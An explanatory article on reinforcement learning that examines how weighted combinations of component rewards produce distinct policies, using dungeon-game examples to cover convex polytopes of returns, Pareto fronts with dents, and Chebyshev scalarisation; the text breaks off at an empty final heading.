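# Weighted Combinations of Reward Functions as a Source of Diverse Policies

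## What does it mean for a controller to choose among weighted rewards?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a program that plays a game or steers a robot, learns from rewards. A designer writes a reward function, which gives the agent a number after each action, and a training algorithm adjusts the agent's behaviour to maximise the total. Some designers write several reward functions for the same agent, for instance one for exploring and one for staying fed. They can multiply each function by a weight and add the results, and each choice of weights defines its own behaviour. A higher-level part of the agent, the controller, can pick the weights while the agent acts and change them when the situation changes.

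### States, rewards and returns

The standard mathematical description of such a problem is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states the agent can be in, a set of actions it can take, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state, a reward function, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means the next state depends only on the current state and action. When a game hides most of its map, a single screen rarely meets this condition, so designers often treat the history of observations as the state.

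A policy is a rule that gives, for every state, the probability of taking each action. The return is the total reward from some moment on, with later rewards shrunk by the discount factor:

G = r(0) + γ·r(1) + γ²·r(2) + …

Here r(t) is the reward at step t. A policy's value function gives the expected return from each state for an agent that follows the policy from there. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected return.

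A game character stands in a corridor with one coin a single move to the left and two coins four moves to the right. The game ends when the character picks up either pile. The reward is the number of coins, and γ is 0.9. The starting square has a value of 1 under the policy "go left" and 0.9³ × 2, or about 1.46, under "go right", so going right is optimal. Under "go right", the next square to the right has a value of 1.62 because the coins are one move closer. A policy that picks a direction at the start with equal probability and then keeps going gives the starting square the average of the two values, about 1.23. If the designer lowers γ to 0.5 without changing the corridor, the two coins are worth only 0.25 from the start, and going left becomes optimal.

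Murphy (2024) explains in *Reinforcement Learning* that the discount factor γ serves two purposes. It keeps the return finite when an interaction has no fixed end, provided that the rewards are bounded and γ is below 1. It also favours reaching a goal sooner. At γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it is fifteen steps away and 0.84 if it is seventeen steps away. γ can also be interpreted as an assumption that the interaction ends at each step with probability 1 − γ. Under that assumption, an interaction would last about 100 steps on average at γ = 0.99 and about 1,000 at γ = 0.999.

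### Options, controllers and low-level policies

A long task is hard to learn one small action at a time. *Scalable Option Learning in High-Throughput Environments* (Henaff, Fujimoto and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a person travelling from New York to Paris. If the actions are joint movements and the learner is trained to minimize its distance to Paris, it can get stuck in the easternmost corner of a room. The good route may begin with a subway ride away from Paris, which a learner that tries to get closer at every step is unlikely to discover.

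One remedy is to let the agent decide on two time scales. Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, introduced the option, a behaviour that runs for several time steps before control returns to whatever selected it. An option has a policy, a termination condition that gives the probability of stopping in each state, and an initiation set of states where it can begin. In their example of opening a door, the policy is to reach for the knob, grasp it and turn it, the option terminates when the door is open, and the initiation set contains only states where a door is present. A primitive action, which the environment carries out directly, is also an option, one that lasts exactly one step.

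The controller is a policy over options. It selects an option, the low-level policy takes primitive actions until that option ends, and then the controller selects again. The controller's problem is a semi-Markov decision process, which is like an MDP except that each choice can take a different amount of time. In Henaff and colleagues' system, the controller also chooses how long the option will run, from powers of two between 1 and 128 steps. A controller that always chose 128 would make eight decisions in a thousand steps, while the low-level policy would make a thousand.

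Researchers have obtained the low-level behaviours in several ways. A 1996 survey, also titled *Reinforcement Learning*, describes a 1990 system in which Maes and Brooks fixed the behaviours by hand and the system learned only how to switch between them. A year later, Mahadevan and Connell instead fixed the switching rule and trained each behaviour on its own reward function. Others trained the behaviours first and the switching afterwards. Henaff and colleagues train both at once, with one hand-written reward function per option.

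### Two kinds of reward

The rewards in such a system serve different purposes. The controller tries to maximise the task reward, which measures what the designer ultimately cares about. The component rewards train the low-level policy, and one of them may be the same as the task reward.

Suppose the character in the corridor now lives in a large dungeon, and the designer writes three component rewards. The exploring reward gives a point for each newly revealed square of the map, the eating reward a point for each unit of food, and the fighting reward a point for each unit of experience, which comes mostly from killing monsters. The task reward is the exploring reward alone, so eating earns the controller nothing directly. The controller can still benefit from calling for eating, because a character that starves reveals no more of the map. *Hierarchical Behaviour Spaces* (Matthews, Kanervisto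 and colleagues, 2026) used some similar rewards in the dungeon game NetHack, where the task reward was also one of the components.

The low-level policy doesn't need this foresight about the task. In the system of Henaff and colleagues, each option learns to maximise its own reward as if it would run for the rest of the episode, even though the controller may stop it after a few steps. The training algorithm adds up the rewards the option collected before it was stopped, plus a learned estimate of what it would have collected had it continued. An eating option therefore learns to eat well over the long run, and the controller decides when the character has eaten enough.

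### The weighted reward

With n component rewards r₁ to rₙ and a weight vector w = (w₁, …, wₙ), the weighted reward is

r_w = w₁·r₁ + w₂·r₂ + … + wₙ·rₙ

If the character reveals two squares and gains one point of experience in a single step, weights of ½ for exploring, ¼ for eating and ¼ for fighting give it a reward of ½ × 2 + ¼ × 0 + ¼ × 1 = 1.25. Combining rewards into one number with a weighted sum is called linear scalarisation. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) explains that each weight fixes how much one unit of its component adds to the total. The units therefore matter as much as the weights. If the designer switches from counting food in rations to counting it in grams, the eating reward grows several hundredfold, and the old weights produce a character that eats far too much.

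Multiplying all the weights by the same positive number c leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. Every reward becomes c times as large, so the return of every course of events does too, and so does the expected return of every policy. In the corridor, multiplying the coin reward by ten turns returns of 1 and 1.46 into 10 and 14.6, and going right is still the better policy. The proof in *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?* (2019) uses only the linearity of expectation, and *Policy invariance under reward transformations* treats the fact as familiar from utility theory. The number c must be positive because zero would make all policies equally good and a negative number would reverse their order.

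Only the proportions between the weights matter, so a designer can fix their sum without losing any optimal policy. The usual choice is the simplex, the set of weight vectors whose entries are non-negative and sum to one. *Statistically Distinct Plans for Multi-Objective Task Assignment* (2023) uses the same set "without loss of generality" for a problem of routing and assigning tasks. With n rewards, the simplex has n − 1 dimensions, so it is a line segment for two rewards and a triangle for three. Each corner puts all the weight on a single component reward. Dividing any other nonzero vector of non-negative weights by its sum gives a point on the simplex. For example, (1, 1, 0) and (3, 3, 0) both become (½, ½, 0).

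The simplex excludes negative weights, so a controller restricted to it can set the weight on fighting to zero but cannot penalise fighting. A designer who wants policies that actively avoid fights has to add a component reward for avoiding them.

The invariance holds for exact optimal policies under the plain return. Many training methods add a bonus for entropy, or randomness in what the agent does, so that it keeps trying different actions. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, describe one such objective, in which a coefficient sets the importance of entropy relative to reward. Multiplying the rewards by ten while leaving that coefficient alone has the same effect on the policy as dividing the coefficient by ten, and the policy becomes less random. The overall size of the weights can therefore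 affect the policy in practice. An entropy bonus may partly explain why Matthews and colleagues got marginally better results when they did not normalise the weights, even though this let the controller specify the same trade-off in more than one way.

### A few behaviours or a space of them

The same n component rewards can be used in two designs. The first gives each reward its own option, as Henaff and colleagues do. The dungeon character then has an exploring option, an eating option and a fighting option. The controller can run these in any order and for various lengths of time, but at any moment it has only three behaviours to choose from. The second design lets the controller pick any weight vector in the simplex, and the low-level policy then tries to maximise the matching weighted reward. With three rewards, the simplex is a triangle whose corners correspond to the three original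 options, and every other point is a mixture of rewards that the first design doesn't offer.

A fork in the dungeon with three one-way passages illustrates the difference. The table gives the discounted total that each passage would earn on two of the component rewards. The fighting reward has a weight of zero.

| Passage | Exploring total | Eating total | Weighted total at ½ and ½ |
|---|---|---|---|
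| North | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Middle | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| South | 0 | 10 | 5 |

The exploring option goes north and the eating option goes south. No schedule of switching between them takes the middle passage, because neither option enters it. Yet the middle passage is the best of the three for any exploring weight between 0.3 and 0.7, including equal weights, so changing the weights does not always change the behaviour.

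The second design also changes what makes a good component reward. A reward with its own option has to produce sensible behaviour by itself, at least for a while, but a reward that the controller mixes with others only has to add a useful direction. Matthews and colleagues describe their reward functions as "axes of behaviour" and would like each to pull the agent in a direction that the others do not. A reward that would make the agent fail if it followed nothing else can still be useful at a weight of 0.1.

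Matthews and colleagues named their version of this design Hierarchical Behaviour Spaces. An earlier method, the Option Keyboard of Barreto and colleagues (2019), also let a high-level policy choose linear combinations of reward-like signals.

### Why a designer would want this

Good component rewards are scarce. Skalse and colleagues note that writing a reward function by hand for a complex real-world task is often very hard, and Henaff and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes more prior knowledge than methods that learn from the task reward alone. A designer who has written five useful reward functions therefore has good reason to want more than five behaviours from them.

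It is also hard to know the right balance in advance. The obvious alternative to a controller is to add the rewards together with weights that stay fixed for the whole episode, and to search for the best weights. That search soon becomes impractical. For a non-hierarchical agent in NetHack, Matthews and colleagues considered three possible sizes for each of four additional rewards, which makes 81 combinations. They wanted five training runs of each because results in the game vary so much, and a run tended to need more than ten billion time steps to converge. They tested only each reward separately and all four together.

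Even a complete search would have found only a single fixed weighting, which has to be a compromise between situations that call for different behavior. A well-fed character in an unexplored part of the dungeon should mostly explore. When it is close to starving, it should look for food, and a few turns later it may have to fight a monster that stands between it and the food. A controller can give eating more weight when the character is hungry and go back to exploring afterwards. However, the low-level policy then has to behave well under many weightings, and the controller has to learn which of them help.

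These definitions leave open how many distinct behaviours a few weighted rewards can produce, which trade-offs no fixed weighting can reach, and how much an agent gains when its weights change as it acts. Other open questions are how to learn or assemble the behaviours in practice, and whether the idea works in experiments with NetHack, robotics and language models.

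## How many different behaviours can a few weighted rewards produce?

At the fork in the dungeon, the middle passage was the best choice for a range of weights. In larger problems too, the best policy often stays the same when the weights change slightly, and switches only once they have changed enough. Treating each policy as a point in space helps us count the behaviours that a set of rewards can produce.

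### Policies as points

A policy's vector return is the list of its expected discounted totals for each component reward. With two rewards, the list is a pair of numbers, so each policy is a point on a plane. The table lists four policies for the dungeon character, with a weight of w on exploring and 1 − w on eating.

| Policy | Exploring return | Eating return | Weighted return |
|---|---|---|---|
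| A | 1 | 0 | w |
| B | 0 | 1 | 1 − w |
| C | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| D | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

A is the north passage, C the middle and B the south, with their totals divided by ten. D is a fourth passage that offers a little of both rewards. As before, C is best for 0.3 < w < 0.7, although it is not best under either reward alone. D is never best, because C earns more of both rewards.

The character could also choose a passage at random. If it flips a coin between A and C, its expected return is (0.85, 0.35), halfway between the two points. By changing the probabilities of the four passages, it can get any expected return in the four-sided figure with corners A, C, B and D, and none outside it.

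This picture also holds for problems with more than a single fork. In *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?*, Li, Ju and Shroff (2024) consider problems with finitely many states and actions, a discount factor below 1 and a nonzero chance of starting in each state. They prove that the achievable vector returns form a closed convex polytope, which is a polygon for two rewards and a flat-faced solid for three. Each corner is achieved by a deterministic policy, one that always takes the same action in the same state.

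The flat sides can be explained by a way of counting visits that *The Max-Min Formulation of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Park, Byeon and colleagues, 2024) also uses. For every state and action, one counts how often a policy takes that action in that state, discounting later visits by a factor γ per step. These counts can't be negative, and the discounted visits to a state must equal the chance of starting there plus γ times the visits that lead into it. There are finitely many of these conditions and all are linear, so the possible counts form a polytope. The return on each reward is the sum of the counts multiplied by the rewards. This is a linear function of the counts, so the possible returns also form a polytope.

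Luo and Pappas (2026), in *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes*, prove the matching result for long-run average costs. They also note that although every corner of the returns polytope comes from a deterministic policy, some deterministic policies may not produce a corner. There can be far fewer corners than deterministic policies. A problem with five states and five actions has 5⁵ = 3,125 deterministic policies, many of which may have returns in the interior.

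A weight vector is a direction in this space. All points on a line at right angles to it have the same weighted return, and sliding the line in that direction raises the return. The best achievable point is the last one the line touches as it leaves the polygon. This is normally a single corner, but in a tie every point on an edge is equally good, including its two corners. A designer who wants to maximise a weighted sum therefore never needs a policy that acts at random.

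Non-negative weights point up, to the right, or somewhere in between, so they never lead to D, a corner on the lower left. Weights of −½ and −½ would make D the best of the four, but they lie outside the simplex.

### Where the behaviour switches

The best weighted return at the fork is the largest of w, 1 − w and 0.7. As w rises from 0 to 1, this return falls linearly from 1 to 0.7, stays level between w = 0.3 and w = 0.7, then rises linearly back to 1. Each policy's weighted return is a straight line in w, and the optimal value is the highest of these lines at each point, so it is convex and piecewise linear. Park and colleagues prove that both properties hold for sequential problems with any number of rewards and from every starting state.

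Each straight piece covers a set of weights for which one corner of the polytope is best. These sets, or cells, divide the simplex into segments for two rewards and polygons for three. Each cell is convex, so a policy that is best under two weight vectors is also best under every weight vector on the line between them. A designer who finds that the same policy is optimal at w = 0.4 and at w = 0.6 doesn't need to search in between.

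The polytope has finitely many corners, so the simplex has finitely many cells. A controller can set w to any number between 0 and 1, but at this fork those weightings produce only three behaviours, and moving w from 0.35 to 0.65 does not change the behaviour.

A cell fixes the vector return but not every detail of the behaviour. If two routes through a room earn the same total of each reward, they are the same point on the graph and no weights can separate them. At the boundaries between cells, policies with different vector returns can also tie. Park and colleagues give an example with a single state and three actions, which earn (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1) at every step. Under equal weights, the first two actions tie at 1.5. An agent that always takes one of them earns nothing on the other reward, while an agent that chooses between them with equal probability earns 1.5 of each on average.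 All of these policies have the same weighted sum.

Li and colleagues also prove that neighbouring corners of the polytope differ in the action taken in just one state, except in a special set of problems that a random draw has zero probability of landing in. Crossing an ordinary boundary between cells therefore changes one decision. At the fork, that change sends the character down a different passage, but in a large game it might only affect what the character does in one rarely visited room. So there can be many more cells than behaviours that a person watching the game would tell apart.

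The number of behaviours is finite because the problem is finite. Suppose instead that a robot picks any speed x between 0 and 1, with rewards of x for progress and −x² for saving energy. If the weights are w on progress and 1 − w on saving energy, the best speed is w / (2(1 − w)) until it reaches the maximum at w = 2/3. Every weight below 2/3 gives a different speed, so in this case a continuum of weights produces a continuum of behaviours.

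An entropy bonus also smooths the switches. In the single-state example, it makes the agent choose each action with a probability that depends exponentially on the action's weighted reward. If the entropy coefficient is 0.1, raising the first weight from 0.50 to 0.51 increases the share of the (3, 0) action from about 50% to about 64%. Every change in the weights now changes the policy a little, but near the boundary the policy is still mostly a blend of the two actions that are best on either side.

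### Counting the cells

A convex coverage set contains a best policy for every weight vector in the simplex. In the example, A, B and C form such a set. The coin flip between A and C is also optimal at w = 0.7, but it only ties with policies already in the set. The set of all policies that are optimal for at least one weight vector is often infinite, because policies can randomise in infinitely many ways. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) notes that a convex coverage set can be much smaller. The smallest one has one policy per cell, not counting cells that consist only of ties.

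Suppose the character passes ten junctions in a fixed order. At each one it can enter a room with something to explore or a room with food, and the ratio of exploration to food differs from junction to junction. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways to make the ten choices. If exploration has weight w and food has weight 1 − w, then at a junction with e units of exploration and f units of food, exploring is better when w·e > (1 − w)·f, which means when w > f / (e + f). As w rises from 0 to 1, the character switches from food to exploring at one junction at a time, so the two rewards produce eleven of the 1,024 possible behaviours.

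With a third reward, such as fighting, the possible weights form a triangle instead of a segment, and each junction can have a switching line instead of a switching point. Ten lines cut a triangle into at most 56 regions, so there are at most 56 behaviours. The same calculation gives at most 176 for four rewards and 386 for five. The maximum rises even though the number of choices stays the same, because each extra reward gives the designer another way to separate them.

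Experiments with larger random problems show similar growth. *Computing Convex Coverage Sets for Faster Multi-objective Coordination* (Roijers, Whiteson and Oliehoek, 2015) studied teams of agents that each choose one action, with payoffs that depend on small groups of agents. The payoffs on each objective were drawn independently at random. With five objectives, the convex coverage set had 65 members on average for 10 agents and 1,575 for 30 agents. That is a large set of behaviours to learn, but a tiny fraction of the joint actions available to 30 agents, which number more than a billion even if each agent has only two actions.

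The convex coverage set grew much more slowly in their mining problem, where villages send vans of workers to nearby mines and the two objectives are gold and silver. Its size increased linearly with the number of villages, much as it does with the number of junctions when there are two rewards.

*Stochastic Multi-Objective Multi-Armed Bandits* (2025) describes an experiment with a single state and options whose average payoffs are uniformly random on each objective. The Pareto front, the set of options that no other option beats on one objective without doing worse on another, grew from about four or five options with two objectives to more than 27 with five objectives and 100 options. The smallest convex coverage set lies within the Pareto front, so these counts are upper limits on its size.

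*Constructing an Optimal Behavior Basis for the Option Keyboard* (Alegre, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) states that the number of policies in a convex coverage set often grows exponentially with the number of component rewards, which makes a complete set impractical to compute in complex tasks. The random experiments are consistent with that growth, but they probably show more variety than a designer would get from the same number of hand-written rewards, because rewards for the same game often overlap more than independent random payoffs do.

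### What happens when one weight goes up

The order in which the behaviours appear is not arbitrary. Let J be the vector return of a policy that is optimal under weights w, and J′ the vector return of a policy that is optimal under weights w′. Each policy does at least as well as the other under its own weights:

w·J ≥ w·J′ and w′·J′ ≥ w′·J

Adding the two inequalities and collecting the terms gives

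(w − w′)·(J − J′) ≥ 0

Now suppose that w equals w′ except that the weight on the first reward is larger by δ > 0. Every other term in the product is zero, which leaves δ·(J₁ − J′₁) ≥ 0. Therefore J₁ ≥ J′₁, so raising one weight alone never lowers the optimal policy's return on that reward.

Raising a reward's weight doesn't always raise its return. At the fork, the best policy's exploring return is 0 when w is below 0.3, 0.7 when w is between 0.3 and 0.7, and 1 when w is above 0.7. The returns on the other rewards can go up or down as the weight rises.

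On the simplex, the weights must sum to one, so a designer cannot raise one weight without lowering others. If all the other weights shrink in the same proportion, the guarantee that the raised reward's return will not fall still holds, since only the proportions between weights matter. If the extra weight comes from just one other reward, the guarantee can fail. Suppose that policy E earns (1, 1, 0) on exploring, eating and fighting, and policy F earns (0.9, 0, 3). Under weights of (0.2, 0.6, 0.2), E scores 0.80 and F scores 0.78, so E is better. Moving weight from eating to exploring gives (0.4, 0.4, 0.2), and now F is better, with 0.96 to E's 0.80. The exploring return has dropped from 1 to 0.9 even though its weight doubled, because eating also lost weight relative to fighting, and F is much better at fighting.

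The derivation assumes exactly optimal policies, so a quick test based on it can reveal when a trained agent falls short of optimal. If the agent's measured return on a reward clearly falls when only the weight on that reward is raised, at least one of the policies trained before and after the change is not optimal for its weights.

### Which rewards give many behaviours

Two rewards produce different behaviours only if they conflict. A robot with one reward for its left arm and another for its right arm may be able to maximise both at once. If it can, the same policy is best under every weighting and the simplex has a single cell, no matter how independent the arms are.

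Conflict between rewards isn't enough to produce many behaviours. Suppose one reward gives the dungeon character a point for each level it descends and takes one away for each level it climbs, while a second reward does the reverse. The weighted sum is (2w − 1) times the first reward, so the character heads down when w is above ½ and up when w is below ½, with no behaviour in between. The ten junctions would also produce only two behaviours if they all traded food for exploration at the same rate, because they would all switch at the same weight. Producing many behaviours requires many decisions that trade the rewards against each other at different rates.

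Producing many behaviours also requires some independent control over the rewards. Alegre and colleagues note that an earlier method for choosing base policies assumes that an agent can control each reward independently, and that this is often false in complex tasks. If nearly all the food in the dungeon came from dead monsters, the returns on eating and fighting would rise and fall together, and three rewards would offer little more variety than two. In the extreme case, a new reward that is a sum of the existing rewards with non-negative weights adds no behaviours, because any weighting that includes it is equivalent to some weighting of the old rewards.

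Park and Sung (2025), in *Reward Dimension Reduction for Scalable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, use such overlap and aim to handle as many as sixteen objectives, where most benchmarks have two to four. Their method learns a smaller set of rewards, each a sum of the original ones with positive coefficients. Every weighting of the smaller set is then also a weighting of the original set, so the compression can lose behaviours but cannot create new ones. They justify it by saying that real objectives are often correlated, and give speed and safety in a self-driving car as an example. Merging rewards that rise together loses little, but speed and safety conflict, and merging conflicting rewards can remove the trade-offs that the designer wanted to control.

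Scale matters too, because a reward with much larger numbers can dominate even at a small weight, as Li and colleagues warn. In the example of the four policies, multiplying the exploring reward by 100 turns A into (100, 0) and C into (70, 0.7). There are still three cells, because changing the weights can always undo a change of scale. But C is now best only for w between about 0.004 and 0.023, and A is best for all larger w, which is almost the whole range.

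After the change of scale, a controller that can set w to any value can still produce every behaviour, but one with only a few weights to choose from may not. If it can give each reward a weight of 0, ½ or 1, the possible shares for exploring are 0, ⅓, ½, ⅔ and 1. These settings produce A, B and C with the original scales, but only A and B after the change.

Matthews and colleagues used three evenly spaced levels for each weight in NetHack, so the scales of their rewards mattered. They set the scales by hand, from 0.1 for food to 250 for armour, which makes one point of armour worth as much as 2,500 units of food. With five rewards, the three levels allow 243 settings. If the levels are 0, ½ and 1, those settings give 211 different sets of proportions between the weights. Matthews and colleagues got better results with three levels than with continuous weights, even though the coarse levels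 exclude some policies.

### Can two rewards produce any behaviour?

Matthews and colleagues motivate their method by claiming that interpolating between two rewards "can induce arbitrary behaviour that is not present at either extremes". Policy C confirms part of this claim.

The word "arbitrary" is also defensible if the designer is free to choose the rewards. For any behaviour, the designer can pick a reward r* that it maximises, such as one point whenever the character does what the designer has in mind, and a large, unrelated reward b, such as 100 points for every step north. The two component rewards are then r* + b and r* − b. With all the weight on the first, the character goes north whenever it can, and with all the weight on the second, it avoids going north. At equal weights, b cancels out and the chosen behaviour is optimal. But the designer must already know r* to do this, so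 there is no need to interpolate.

The claim is much too strong once the rewards are fixed. No weighting in the simplex makes D optimal, and at the ten junctions two rewards reach only 11 of the 1,024 possible combinations, or about 1%. Matthews and colleagues add that the effect grows with the number of rewards. Adding a reward can never reduce the effect, because giving the new reward zero weight recovers every earlier weighting, but a redundant reward doesn't increase it. Even five well-chosen rewards would reach at most 386 of the 1,024 combinations.

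## Which trade-offs can no fixed weighting reach?

No weights in the simplex select policy D at the fork, but this does not matter because C earns more of both rewards. Other unreachable policies are harder to dismiss because no other policy beats them on every reward, and some users would want them. Most of the debate about these policies comes from multi-objective reinforcement learning, where the aim differs from a controller's.

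### Good trade-offs for an unknown user

In multi-objective reinforcement learning, each reward stands for something a person wants, but the person may not yet know how to trade one against another. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* gives the example of a public transport system that should keep both travel times and pollution low. Planners can convert both into money, but the price of pollution credits changes constantly, and computing a new plan every day may take too long. They can instead prepare a set of policies in advance that includes a best one for every price. The choice is harder when a new train line would block a beautiful view, because nobody can put a reliable number on the view. People can still look at several finished plans and choose one.

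Engineers commonly guess a single reward function instead, watch what the agent does, and adjust the numbers until the behaviour is acceptable. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* argues that this shows the engineer only a few of the possible trade-offs, and that the engineer ends up making choices that belong to someone else, such as the government responsible for a reservoir. It cites two studies of a clutch that should engage both quickly and smoothly. The first got acceptable results with one hand-made reward. The second compared policies from several ways of combining the two aims, and some were better than those in the first study.

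A controller has a fixed task reward and uses the weights only to produce useful behaviours. A missing trade-off is therefore a problem only when it would have raised that reward, whereas in a multi-objective system, which must satisfy an unknown user, it is a problem whenever some user would have chosen it.

### The Pareto front and its dents

One policy dominates another if it earns at least as much of every component reward and more of at least one. The Pareto front is the set of vector returns of policies that no other policy dominates. Anyone who prefers more of each reward, other things being equal, can limit the search to the front.

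Positive weights always select a policy on the Pareto front, because any policy that dominated it would have a higher weighted sum. If a weight is zero, the selected policy may be dominated. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a problem in which two of the options earn (0.8, 0.2) and (0.8, 0.7). With all the weight on the first reward, these options tie, even though (0.8, 0.7) dominates (0.8, 0.2).

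Some policies on the front are not optimal under any weights. Suppose the only three policies earn (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.45, 0.45). None dominates another, so all three are on the front. With weights of w and 1 − w, their weighted returns are w, 1 − w and 0.45. The larger of w and 1 − w is always at least 0.5, so the third policy never has the highest weighted return. If it earned more than 0.5 of each reward, equal weights would select it, as they did the middle passage at the fork.

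Someone might well want the third policy. In an example from the *Survey*, a mining company can send its equipment to a site with one mineral, a site with another, or a poorer site with both. The owner may prefer the poorer site because it partly satisfies two clients, even though no pair of prices would make it the most profitable.

No fixed weighting selects the middle point because the three points form a front with a dent in the middle, so a straight line sliding outwards always touches one of the outer points last. *A Closer Look at Drawbacks of Minimizing Weighted Sums of Objectives* (Das and Dennis, 1997) gave a geometric argument for this limit, which was already well known in optimisation. The paper also explained that evenly spaced weights often give unevenly spaced solutions even when the front has no dent, because the weights correspond to the slope of the front, which can change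 quickly in one part and slowly in another. In the earlier example of a robot choosing its speed, weights on progress of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 give speeds of 0, 0.17, 0.5, 1 and 1, with nothing between half speed and full speed.

Vamplew, Yearwood and colleagues applied the objection to reinforcement learning in *On the limitations of scalarisation for multi-objective reinforcement learning of Pareto fronts* (2008). They argued that a system should produce a set of solutions that approximates the whole Pareto front, and introduced three test problems with known fronts.

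### What a coin flip changes

The third policy is no longer on the front if the agent may choose between policies at random. If it flips a fair coin at the start of each episode and follows the first policy on heads and the second on tails, it earns (0.5, 0.5) on average, more than the third policy's (0.45, 0.45) on both rewards. Biased coins give the other points on the straight line between (1, 0) and (0, 1). This line is the new front, and it has no dent.

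The same thing happens in any problem with finitely many states and actions, because the returns of randomised policies fill a convex polytope. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, proves that every Pareto-optimal policy then maximises some weighted sum in which all the weights are positive. The proof starts from a point R on the front and looks for the largest unweighted sum of returns among the achievable points that are at least as good as R on every reward. R is the only candidate, since any other would dominate it. This search is a linear program, so the requirement to match R on each reward can be replaced by a bonus for that reward. There are non-negative numbers λ₁ to λₙ for which R maximises

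(1 + λ₁)·J₁ + … + (1 + λₙ)·Jₙ

over all achievable vector returns J. Dividing the coefficients by their sum gives positive weights in the simplex. Qiu and colleagues prove a matching result for episodes of fixed length, and they show that it can fail when the agent may use only deterministic policies.

Sometimes an agent can fill a concave region of the Pareto front without randomizing, by alternating between actions. In the earlier single-state problem, three actions earned (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1) at every step. With a discount factor of 0.9, always taking the third action earns (10, 10), while alternating between the first two earns about (15.8, 14.2). The *Survey* uses this example, which goes back to White's work in 1982, to show that a deterministic policy that depends on the time step can dominate one that depends only on the state. But alternating requires a repeated decision, so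 a character that meets a fork of one-way passages only once cannot alternate within an episode.

A coin flip also reproduces only the average returns, not the behaviour. If the three policies are passages in a dungeon, a character that flips between the first two never enters the third. Suppose the third passage contains an item that counts towards the task reward but towards none of the component rewards. The controller can then collect the item only by using the third passage, even though flipping between the other two earns (0.5, 0.5) on average. So the coin flip works better for a user who cares only about average component returns than for a controller with a separate task reward.

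### Ties between the corners

A designer may be unable to select a particular point on the front by setting the weights, even when every point maximises some weighted sum. If the front is the straight line from (1, 0) to (0, 1), all its points tie at equal weights, and at any other weights only one endpoint is optimal. A learner that maximises the weighted sum may therefore return only the endpoints.

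A designer who has the corners can mix them afterwards, but only some mixtures are on the front. At the original fork, a coin flip between A and B gives (0.5, 0.5), which is worse than C's (0.7, 0.7). Mixtures of neighbouring corners, A with C or C with B, are on the front. Neighbours are easy to identify with two rewards, but Li and colleagues note that with three or more, rebuilding the flat faces of the front from a list of corners takes significant further work. Their algorithm starts at one corner, examines the policies that differ from it in a single state, and moves along the front from there, finding the faces as it goes.

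The mixtures can be simple. For long-run average costs, Luo and Pappas consider any score that always improves when one objective improves and the others stay the same. They prove that with K objectives, an optimal policy can be represented as a mixture of at most K deterministic policies from the front. With two rewards, a biased coin flip between two such policies is therefore enough.

### When the objection still holds

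Some decisions should not be made at random. The *Survey* gives the example of choosing a patient's treatment, and the *Practical Guide* describes a reservoir policy that might randomly open the gates and drain all the water towards a nearby town. Good average results would not make that policy acceptable. Grand-Clément adds that randomised policies can be hard to explain to the people who have to use them. If the agent must be deterministic and faces the choice only once, (0.45, 0.45) is on the front again, and no weights select it.

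The objection also holds when each outcome matters by itself. The coin flip averages (0.5, 0.5) over many episodes, but each episode ends with (1, 0) or (0, 1). Suppose a user needs both rewards, so that the utility of an outcome is the smaller of its two totals. The *Practical Guide* distinguishes evaluating a policy by the utility of its average outcome from evaluating it by the average utility of its outcomes.

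| Policy | Utility of the average outcome | Average utility of the outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Always (1, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Fair coin flip | 0.5 | 0 |
| Always (0.45, 0.45) | 0.45 | 0.45 |

The coin flip is best by the first measure and useless by the second. Which measure is right depends on the situation. In the *Practical Guide*'s example, the first suits a commuter with flexible working hours, who can make up for a late day with an early one, and the second suits a commuter who pays a fine for every late arrival. The two measures always agree when the utility is a weighted sum.

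Utilities that are not weighted sums also make learning harder, because the best action can depend on what the agent has already earned. In the *Survey*'s example, the utility is again the smaller of the two totals, and the agent has a final choice between (4, 4) and (0, 5). If it has already earned (3, 3), the first option gives a final utility of 7 and the second gives 3. If it has earned (5, 0), the first gives 4 and the second gives 5. Standard algorithms choose actions by their future rewards alone, so they cannot distinguish these cases unless the state includes the totals so far.

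### Chebyshev scalarisation

There are other ways to turn several returns into one number, and some of them can reach into a dent. The best known in this field is Chebyshev scalarisation, also spelled Tchebycheff. It starts from a reference point z, whose entries are slightly higher than the best achievable return on each reward. A policy with vector return J gets the score

max over i of wᵢ·(zᵢ − Jᵢ)

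and the policy with the lowest score wins. Each term is the policy's weighted shortfall on one reward, and only the largest shortfall counts.

With z = (1, 1) and equal weights, (1, 0) and (0, 1) each have a largest weighted shortfall of 0.5, while (0.45, 0.45) has one of only 0.275. This makes it the best of the three policies above, and it remains the best for any w between about 0.35 and 0.65. If the agent may also choose between policies at random, the best mixture follows (1, 0) with probability w and (0, 1) otherwise, so each weight selects a different point on the line where the weighted sums all tied.

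Qiu and colleagues prove that every Pareto-optimal policy minimises the Chebyshev score for some set of positive weights. Dominated policies may also minimise it, since improving any reward except the one with the largest shortfall leaves the score unchanged. The *Survey* therefore adds a small penalty for the sum of the shortfalls.

The main drawback is that the score is not additive over time. Suppose an agent earns (0, 3) and then (3, 0) without discounting, and that z is (3, 3) with equal weights. Its total is (3, 3), which has no shortfall, but scoring each step separately gives a shortfall of 1.5 both times, or 3 altogether. A designer therefore cannot simply replace the reward function with the formula and run a standard algorithm.

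Qiu and colleagues get around this by using the fact that the largest of several numbers is also their largest possible weighted average. During training, their algorithm shifts a second set of weights towards the reward with the largest shortfall, while it improves the policy for the resulting weighted sum. The algorithm produces a randomised policy, and they leave an efficient algorithm for deterministic policies as an open question.

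### What learners find in practice

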